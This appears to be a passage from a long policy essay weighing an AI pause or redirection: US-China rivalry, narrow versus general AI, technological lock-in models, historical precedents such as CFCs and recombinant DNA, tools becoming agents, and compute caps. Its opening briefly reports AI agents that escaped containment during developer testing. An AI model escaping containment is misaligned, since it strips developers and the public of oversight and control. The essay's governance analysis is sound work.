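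Some of their predictions look weaker than they did in 2025. They argued that a dangerously misguided system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the agents that escaped containment in 2026 showed that a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction less convincing but doesn't refute it, because many people give to charity gladly.

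The largest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. An AI system that could learn a job the way a new employee does might require far less reorganisation than the electric motor did. Narayanan accepts that his framework could fail after such a break with the past. He replies that "self-improvement" could mean anything from automatically adjusting a model's settings to replacing all the world's AI researchers, and he expects early versions to improve easily measured things, such as speed. This forecast is plausible, but companies are pursuing the research as fast as they can, and resilience would be a poor substitute for control if the forecast were wrong.

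If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the growth argument is weaker too, because companies that need decades to reorganise around existing models would lose little from a few years' pause in building new ones.

### Rivalry with China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His allies dismiss such warnings as exaggerated or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Congress is also divided, and Garekar expects neither major legislation nor global cooperation before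 a serious incident.

A better argument than Trump's is that if the United States slowed down alone, somebody else would build the same systems later, and Americans would have less influence over how they worked. People can accept this argument without liking the race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that without global coordination development will continue at breakneck speed.

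Whether racing makes sense depends on what a country fears most. Roughly, it is worthwhile if

rise in the chance of winning × cost of losing > rise in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe.

If racing raised America's chance of coming first from 20 to 70 per cent, but made a global catastrophe five percentage points more likely, it would be worthwhile only if losing to China were at least a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. If racing added only half a percentage point of risk, the threshold would fall to a hundredth. Trump and his critics disagree largely about the size of that added risk.

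The other country's intentions matter too. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Clark summarises a mathematical study of two firms racing towards a disaster. If they trust each other very little, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop falls with the square of the odds that each is rational, so doubling those odds cuts the chance to about a quarter. The result may not apply directly to governments, which also have armies and elections to consider, but it suggests that distrust is a reason to work on verification as well as to race. After Trump met President Xi in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

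Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race in civilian uses of AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a badly run power station mostly harms the country that built it. Their argument excludes military AI, which accounts for much of what worries the US government. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new inventions through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power. A country could therefore build the best models and still fall behind one that made better use of slightly worse ones.

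The argument from rivalry is mainly about speed. It gives the United States a reason to stay ahead in useful AI, but it doesn't show that the most useful AI has to be general and autonomous.

### Whether the benefits need general systems

Opponents of a pause often cite AI's potential benefits in medicine and energy. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* describes how AI could help fight Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, run nuclear reactors more efficiently and control fusion reactors. Specialised systems could do much of this. In 2022, DeepMind showed that a system trained only to shape plasma could do so in a Swiss fusion reactor. Restrictions on general models need not delay such work, although MIRI's limits on chips might.

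AlphaFold provides the best evidence for narrow AI. In 2020, the organisers of a scientific competition gave teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For most of these proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its developers have since released more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Weather forecasting is another success that outsiders can check, by comparing forecasts with the weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its conventional one since early 2025.

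Both successes depended on excellent data. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and weather services have decades of detailed records. General models are most valuable where no such data exists, or where a problem is too small or unusual for anyone to build a specialized system.

Mathematics is the strongest field for AI models so far. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test made up of problems with known answers and run by the research group Epoch AI. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Anyone can rerun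 those checks, but a mathematician must still confirm that each proof establishes the intended statement and that the result matters. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors.

The evidence from software is more mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, though outsiders cannot verify this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

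Narayanan offers an explanation. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that AI does not shorten the rest, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s).

If coding is one third of the work (f) and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (s), a 180 per cent increase, output rises by about 27 per cent. The close match with the measured 30 per cent is partly luck, since the one third is a rough estimate. Even if AI wrote code instantly, output would rise by only 50 per cent until AI could take over the other work too.

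General models have achieved less in laboratory science. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Researchers in Copenhagen say they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Claude may well have contributed, but the case is poor evidence that a general model can make such discoveries unaided.

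Agents have also struggled with open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from unpublished scientific papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, call this early evidence that agents cannot yet do such research. The evidence covers only two cases, and newer models may do better.

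Better AI models, whether narrow or general, would still leave clinical trials as the slowest part of developing a drug. Trials often take 10 to 15 years. If researchers needed four years to find a promising drug and ten to test it, an AI system that found the drug instantly would shorten the process from 14 years to ten. A narrow system could provide much of that speedup. A general one might also help design the trials and recruit patients, but it could not make a disease progress faster to show whether the treatment worked.

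Forbidding general agents would sacrifice fewer benefits than the growth argument implies, at least for now, because the best-confirmed scientific benefits came from narrow systems and Aguirre's ban would still allow a general model that works under close human direction. MIRI's training limits would sacrifice more, because they would prevent companies from developing better general models even for mathematics.

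Much depends on how lawmakers define autonomy. A model that spends days on a proof takes many unsupervised steps, so it might count as highly autonomous under the Future of Life Institute's standards, even if it has no tools for acting on the outside world. Lawmakers could keep most of the benefit to mathematics by restricting what a system can reach instead of how long it can work alone, provided developers can contain it. Software companies would lose more, because their agents' usefulness comes largely from running programs and changing files. Regulators could let the agents do this on isolated copies and require an engineer to approve anything that leaves. This would preserve much of the gain as long as people remain the slowest part of the process.

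## Can a technology's direction be changed on purpose?

Aguirre, Bengio and Acemoglu all want engineers to develop AI differently, which assumes that people can choose a technology's direction. Determinists doubt this. If somebody eventually builds every useful technology, governments can choose only its timing, and an alternative can at best be a stopgap.

### The determinist argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society influences technology, but technical momentum matters more.

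Determinists have some good historical evidence. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had never been born, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Once the parts and the demand exist, several people tend to invent the same thing, so stopping one of them achieves little.

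Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied this reasoning to AI. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he argued that progress keeps accelerating, that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of intelligence, and that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that when one technology levels off, another succeeds it, so overall progress remains exponential. Even if Kurzweil is right about the overall pace, no one can tell from it which technology will come next.

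No evidence can refute the claim that every useful technology eventually gets built, because the claim has no deadline. No country has exploded a bomb larger than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the United States gave up its plans to dig harbours with nuclear explosives. A determinist can always reply that somebody will do these things later, but a delay of 50 years matters a great deal to the people who live through it.

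How useful a technology is also depends on the alternatives. Engineers could have gone on improving the passenger airship, but once airliners could cross the Atlantic in less than a day, hardly anyone wanted to travel by airship. A good substitute can remove the demand for a technology that once looked inevitable.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland: inventors open a door, and people then decide whether to walk through it. The image suits technologies that need widespread adoption better than it suits superintelligence, because a single developer who built it might be enough to cause a disaster. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals the same reason, so the prediction could come true partly because people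 believed it.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Drivers have no preference at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody else joins it.

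His mathematical model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally large groups of buyers. One group naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. Each buyer's benefit is

benefit = initial value + r × number of earlier adopters,

where r is the gain from each earlier adopter of the same technology. Suppose r is 0.5, and people who prefer A start with a value of 10 for A and 8 for B. They will switch to B once it is more than four adopters ahead, because its popularity then outweighs their preference. If the other group has the opposite preferences, either technology can win. When buyers arrive in random order, one of them gets five ahead after 25 buyers on average, and everyone chooses it from then on. An observer who knew everybody's preferences still could not predict the winner.

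The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose instead that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and that B is worth 6 plus 3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B is worth only 6 to whoever adopts it first. After ten buyers A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 36 if those ten had chosen it.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such a path. In the first example, if B were 100 adopters ahead, a government would have to offer a subsidy of more than 48 to get even a buyer who preferred A to choose it. At the start, that buyer would have chosen A without a subsidy. The paper also finds that lock-in can become worse when people try to predict what later buyers will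 choose.

Governments can sometimes break a lock-in by switching everyone at once. Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in 1967. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives railways as an example of lock-in, because each prefers the track gauge that connecting lines use. Railway companies across the American South also switched together in 1886, when they agreed on a new gauge and moved the rails on thousands of miles of track in about two days.

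Critics of the theory set a high standard for calling lock-in harmful. As FindLaw describes it, a better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching must not cost much. Nobody has shown that AI meets this standard, since nobody has built a design such as Scientist AI at full scale. But the standard also excludes alternatives that would have been better if anyone had developed them, and those are the ones that critics of AI's present course worry about losing.

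### A model of redirected research

In Arthur's model, buyers choose between technologies that improve by themselves. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models the researchers who improve them. Its economy makes goods from clean and dirty inputs, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Scientists work on whichever kind they expect to be more profitable, and each success builds on earlier ones. If dirty technology is ahead, scientists keep improving it, its lead grows, and the economy ends in environmental disaster.

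Profits from research depend on three things besides the chance of success. Scientists gain from building on advanced technology and from selling to a large market, both of which favour the leader when the inputs are substitutes. Higher prices for the scarcer input favour the laggard. If clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, these effects combine into approximately

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^(−φ),

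with φ = (1 − α) × (1 − ε).

Here α is the share of income that goes to machines, and ε is the elasticity of substitution. If ε is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of clean inputs makes buyers use about 2 per cent more of them relative to dirty ones.

| Relationship between the inputs | Elasticity if α is 1/3 | What would avert disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 1.5 or more | A temporary subsidy for clean research, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
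| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| Complements | Below 1 | An end to long-run growth |

If clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, clean technology eventually becomes good enough that scientists prefer to work on it without a subsidy, and the use of dirty inputs stops growing. If they are weak substitutes, a subsidy can still move all the scientists to clean technology, but better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, so people buy more of the dirty input too. Complements are worse still, because producing more of anything requires more of both inputs.

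Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a tax on dirty inputs and a research subsidy, since the tax deals with present pollution and the subsidy with future technology. In one of their simulations, a government that used only the tax had to set it 40 times higher at first than one that used both. They also cite evidence that inventors respond to prices. Patents for energy-saving inventions followed energy prices between 1970 and 1994, and manufacturers made air conditioners more efficient after the oil shocks.

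In one variation of the model that matters for AI, research can only make existing dirty machines cleaner, not replace them. The subsidised work then never becomes a profitable rival, so the subsidy has to be permanent. It also slows long-run growth.

### The price of waiting

If α is 1/3 and ε is 2.5, then φ = 2/3 × (−1.5) = −1, and the profit from each kind of research is proportional to the current productivity of the technology it improves. If dirty technology is four times as productive, clean research earns a quarter as much as dirty research. To make clean research more profitable than dirty, a government has to multiply the profits from clean research by just over four, which takes a subsidy of more than 300 per cent.

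If the government waits ten years while the lead widens by 10 per cent a year, the lead grows from 4 to about 10.4 (4 × 1.1¹⁰). Clean research then needs just over ten times its unsubsidised profits.

Delay also makes the subsidy last longer. Suppose clean technology improves by 10 per cent a year once all the scientists work on it, while dirty technology stands still. Clean technology catches up after about 15 years of subsidy if the government acts now, and after about 25 years of subsidy if it waits ten years, so the delay makes the policy end 20 years later. Delay also slows growth more during the switch. With these values, total output is proportional to the sum of the two productivities. After an immediate switch, the economy takes four years to grow as much as it would have grown in one. After the delay, it takes eight.

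Close substitutes make an existing lead harder to overcome. With an elasticity of 4, φ is −2, and a fourfold lead makes dirty research about 16 times as profitable as clean research. The subsidy can still be temporary, but it must start much higher.

Acemoglu and colleagues used elasticities of 3 and 10 and long-run growth of 2 per cent a year only to illustrate their model. With the higher elasticity and a low discount rate, a ten-year delay did as much damage in the model as an 8.5 per cent cut in consumption. They assume that the government can tell clean research from dirty research, a distinction that is much easier to make for a coal plant than for an AI laboratory.

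### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers could easily switch from CFC sprays to other propellants or hand pumps, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

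CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The promising alternatives cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more. DuPont resumed the search in 1986, after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole and governments began negotiating over CFCs.

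The next year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC use in rich countries by the end of the 1990s. They signed it before anyone could supply good substitutes for every purpose. Chemical companies now had a guaranteed market, and they brought out replacements so quickly that rich countries moved up the deadline and ended nearly all production by 1996.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country could not stay out and take over the export trade. Poorer countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and a fund paid their additional costs. Members could tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. Every country eventually joined. In the 2010s, scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC from measurements of the air. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions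 then fell again.

Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but trap heat. Over a century, the most common one warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs were worse for both the climate and ozone, so the switch was still an improvement. But demand for cooling kept growing, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over the following decades. The original negotiators had judged the substitutes mainly by their effect on ozone, and the industry had to change direction a second time.

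### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the virus caused tumours in rodents and the bacteria might escape, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of gene transfer. Researchers appear to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until about 150 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and most agreed that work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into detailed rules in 1976 and kept a ban on some experiments.

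The rules required secure laboratories and, for riskier work, weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that would soon die if it escaped, because it needed nutrients absent from the human gut and bile would kill it. Researchers could pursue the same discoveries in a safer host, though the fragile bacteria were hard to grow.

The pause mostly changed biologists' methods rather than their goals. The rules did influence one important product, insulin. They were less strict about genes built from chemicals than about genes taken from human cells, and the new company Genentech used chemically built genes to produce insulin in 1978. Regulators approved the drug in 1982. By then the health institutes had relaxed many of the rules because experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

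This pause was easier than a pause in AI would be because few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same government agency for funding, and scientists expected to lose only months. They also worried mainly about accidents, which nobody wanted. The organisers left weapons off the agenda. In the same decade, the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, although it had signed a treaty banning such weapons.

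### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow down neutrons. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but they need enriched uranium. In the 1950s Canada developed reactors that used heavy water, while Britain and France preferred gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, and light water was not the obvious choice for power stations.

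Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose a pressurised light water design. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, engineers adapted a naval design, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Compactness matters much less on land, but engineers already had years of experience with light water.

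Public and private money then extended the light-water reactor's lead. The American government offered its allies enriched uranium on attractive terms. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen power stations at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. The sales convinced other electricity companies that the technology was ready, and they placed many orders. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, and Britain eventually ordered a light-water plant. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and sold some abroad, so a determined government could keep an alternative in use, even if it couldn't make it dominant.

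It is less clear whether the world chose badly. Cowan reports that light-water reactors are considered inferior to other designs, but the rivals never had as much development, so nobody can be sure how good they would have become. Britain's experience with advanced gas-cooled reactors gives some reason for caution, since one station, Dungeness B, took more than 20 years to enter full commercial operation.

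Later attempts to change course mostly failed. Governments spent heavily on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use, but electricity companies rarely wanted them. Operators, fuel factories and safety regulators all had experience with water-cooled reactors. All reactors produce the same electricity, so they are very close substitutes. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues implies that a leader in such a market is especially hard to overtake. Governments paid for research on alternative reactors but seldom guaranteed enough orders to make those reactors cheap.

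### Which conditions AI meets

| Condition | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Light-water reactors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable substitute | Yes, for most uses | Yes, safer host bacteria | Yes, but less developed | For some tasks |
| Few organisations to persuade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few leading developers, but many users |
| Cost of switching | Moderate | Low | Very high once built | Rising as businesses adopt agents |
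| Money or markets for the alternative | A fund and guaranteed demand | Existing research grants | Research money, few orders | Mostly research money |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of trade | Loss of grants | None | None so far |

AI's present direction is also partly accidental. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) treat today's models as products of particular choices, and ask which small decisions had large effects and which abandoned projects might have led elsewhere. Graphics cards are a plausible example, and their role resembles that of submarines in the spread of light-water reactors. Nvidia designed the cards for video games, but they also suited the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two of them to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that easily beat its rivals. Chip makers then improved their products for neural networks, which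 made those networks more attractive to other researchers.

How companies define success also influences the direction of the field. Fletcher and Khan note that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and Google by cognitive tasks. A company that measures progress by how much paid work its systems can do will tend to build systems that replace workers.

Businesses may add a stronger form of lock-in. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that new path dependencies appear as AI takes over the making of software. Agents now use specifications, code, tests and records of past work to decide their next step. A company that organises all of these around agents would find it expensive to return to tools that wait for instructions. She addresses the direction of change and does not measure how much switching would cost.

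AI is still more flexible than nuclear power. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and within a few years it had replaced most earlier designs for language. A reactor may run for 60 years, whereas companies replace their models every few months. The same chips can train a protein model or a general one. Companies' investments in their staff, customers and habits are the ones most likely to keep them on the present path.

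Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI tools and autonomous general systems. It probably varies by task, since narrow systems already do well where data are plentiful and poorly where problems are unusual. A policy might therefore need to be only temporary in medicine but permanent in software. Some alternatives depend on general models. Drexler would build his services from them, and ARIA expects commercial models to help prove that software is secure. Such alternatives are partly complements to general models, and would not remove the demand for better ones.

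Safety research on general AI models resembles the version of the economic model in which scientists clean up dirty machines. This research may be essential, but governments should not expect it to take over the market and pay for itself. A design like Scientist AI could do both if customers came to prefer it, so governments have a reason to fund working products as well as theory.

Methods shared by general and narrow AI models both help and hinder redirection. If discoveries about general models also improve narrow ones, the narrow ones start less far behind. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results can hold even with some sharing of this kind. But work on narrow models may also improve general ones, so a subsidy for tools could make autonomous systems better too. Public funders would do more for redirection by paying for things that mainly help tools, such as medical data and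 hospital trials.

A larger difference, which Bostrom pointed out, is that a little cheating does little harm to the ozone layer, while a single violation could unleash some other dangers. People who fear such a danger from superintelligence need a restriction as well as a subsidy, and need it before the dangerous system exists. For people more worried about lost jobs, it would help a good deal if most companies changed direction.

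The same difference affects what one country can do alone. An earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in rich countries alone might avert a global environmental disaster if the inputs were close enough substitutes. By analogy, the United States could make tools so good and cheap that companies elsewhere chose them too. This might work for ordinary business software, but it is less likely to work for a government that wants superintelligence for military power, because a better medical tool is no substitute for a weapon.

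Companies also have to believe that a policy will last. DuPont abandoned its search for CFC substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed it when a treaty seemed close, well before any limit took effect. AI companies have so far seen voluntary promises and a divided Congress, and investors who expect autonomous agents to win will keep funding them. Organised opposition could change those expectations, and Jedlička criticises forecasts that leave it out. A law with a fixed starting date, together with large orders for permitted systems, would change them more reliably.

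Governments would also have to choose the measure of success carefully. Submarine designers wanted compactness and ozone negotiators wanted less chlorine, and people later had to deal with the problems those measures left out. An AI policy that rewarded only low autonomy could make the same mistake and overlook dangerous tools that have little autonomy. The members of the Montreal Protocol could correct their policy because they had regular scientific reviews and a quick way to change the limits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a correction.

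## Can the line between permitted and forbidden AI be held?

If the forbidden work would earn more than the permitted work, somebody has to keep companies from returning to it. Redirection then includes a halt on the forbidden work, even though people often recommend redirection as a gentler choice than a halt.

Suppose a company can earn $80 million a year from a tool and $100 million from a forbidden agent. A fine will deter it only if

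chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

If a company expects to gain $20 million by breaking the rules and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $80 million to deter it, which a government could impose. If the company expects superintelligence to be worth $1 trillion, the fine would have to exceed $4 trillion, which no company could pay. Governments would have to prevent the attempt instead of punishing it, and that would require many of the measures in MIRI's proposed halt.

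Some redirections, however, have lasted without policing. Airlines do not buy airships, even though no law stops them. A temporary subsidy for clean research can also be enough to produce a lasting shift where clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes.

A policy to protect jobs can also work despite some cheating, so it may not need a ban. A policy to prevent superintelligence needs a ban until the permitted systems match the forbidden ones for every purpose that matters to a potential violator, including war, though they may never do so.

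A thriving permitted industry would help enforce such a ban by giving engineers and investors something legal and profitable to do. But it would also maintain a large supply of chips and skilled people that could quickly be redirected to forbidden AI if enforcement failed.

### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky's suggestion that AI could remain a tool. He argued that agents would outcompete tools because they are better at both acting and learning.

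The argument for letting AI act, rather than only advise, starts with how much time people take. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would usually prefer to get there without driving.

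Branwen argues that an agent has an advantage in learning because it can choose what to study. A conventional medical trial might give each of five drugs to the same number of patients. An adaptive trial assigns more patients to the comparisons that are still uncertain and can stop early, so it often yields as much information from fewer people. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

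This second argument is weaker against Aguirre's proposal than it looks. Many of the choices Branwen lists happen inside the computation, such as attention, which gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others. Today's language models all use attention, and a chatbot that uses it can still be a tool, because choosing what to compute is different from being able to send emails or spend money. The claim that an agent can always refrain from acting also assumes that it will refrain when it should.

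Events since 2025 support Branwen's prediction about demand, at least in software. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, that spring. By 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the company's code. No law or subsidy pushed the companies towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

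Software is an unusually easy case, though, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in some occupations people still mostly use Claude to help with their own work. So there is still a large market for tools, even though the leading companies have moved to agents in their own research.

Whether tools can hold that market depends on what checking is worth. A business has reason to keep a person in charge if

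cost of review < reduction in the chance of a serious mistake × cost of the mistake.

Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The review is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than about $1,100. If agents become a hundred times more reliable and the reviewer still catches nine mistakes in ten, that threshold rises to about $111,000.

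Companies will therefore increasingly choose agents over tools as agents improve, unless review takes less work or mistakes cost them more. Engineers can reduce the work of review by having a program check proofs, or by asking people to approve a few plans instead of every step. Lawmakers can raise the cost of mistakes through liability. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

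A rule against autonomy would also be hard to police, since users can turn a tool into an agent with a short program. A company that runs a model on its own servers could look for this and cut off the customer, but nobody can once the model's weights are public. A rule about large training runs is much easier to enforce, because only a limited number of data centres can handle them.

### How quickly a compute cap loosens

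Better methods weaken even a perfectly enforced cap on training, and the question is how fast. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then

years until a tenfold saving = 1 ÷ log₁₀ g.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, a figure from earlier work by Anson Ho and others that covered the main stage of training from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data.

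| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Source | Time until a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and others, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 7 months |

To get their estimate, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

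ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year and that k was 0.168, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But they had only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama, with which to estimate k. The true rate could lie anywhere between 1, which would mean no saving at all, and 50. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

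The MIRI team used a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, it found the least computation any developer had needed to reach that score, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The rate ranged from about 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 times a year at another, so neither average is very reliable. The team forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

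As a check, the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the computation to train, and performed better. But critics in the comments pointed out that developers may have prepared newer models for these particular tests. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

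Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the savings might come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, lawmakers who restricted research on algorithms would miss much of the problem.

The MIRI team measured catch-up, meaning how fast other developers reach an ability that somebody has already shown to be possible. Followers can go faster than the leader did, partly because they can use the leader's model to produce training data. They could keep doing this under a halt that left today's strongest models in service, so catch-up is the right rate for judging how soon banned abilities would become achievable under a cap. It probably overstates how fast developers would reach abilities that no model has yet shown.

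DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times MIRI's proposed ceiling. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls sixfold each year, developers could train one below the ceiling about nine months later, or about 15 months later if it falls threefold each year.

If governments lowered a cap every year to keep up, it would come to catch a great many harmless projects. At a sixfold cut each year, the Future of Life Institute's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within five years, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The threshold for registering chips has the same problem. To catch the same training run in the same time, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after about 18 months at a sixfold cut each year, or two and a half years at a threefold cut.

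### Whether a small cluster could be enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much more sudden change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of AI for reaching superintelligence, and that researchers will eventually discover a far more efficient kind. His main evidence is the human brain, which runs on very little power and grows from a fairly small genome, yet allows people to found companies and invent new sciences. He concludes that some efficient method of learning must exist.

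Byrnes guesses that a developer could train such an AI to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then build superintelligence, and he thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research, which a small team could complete before any government noticed.

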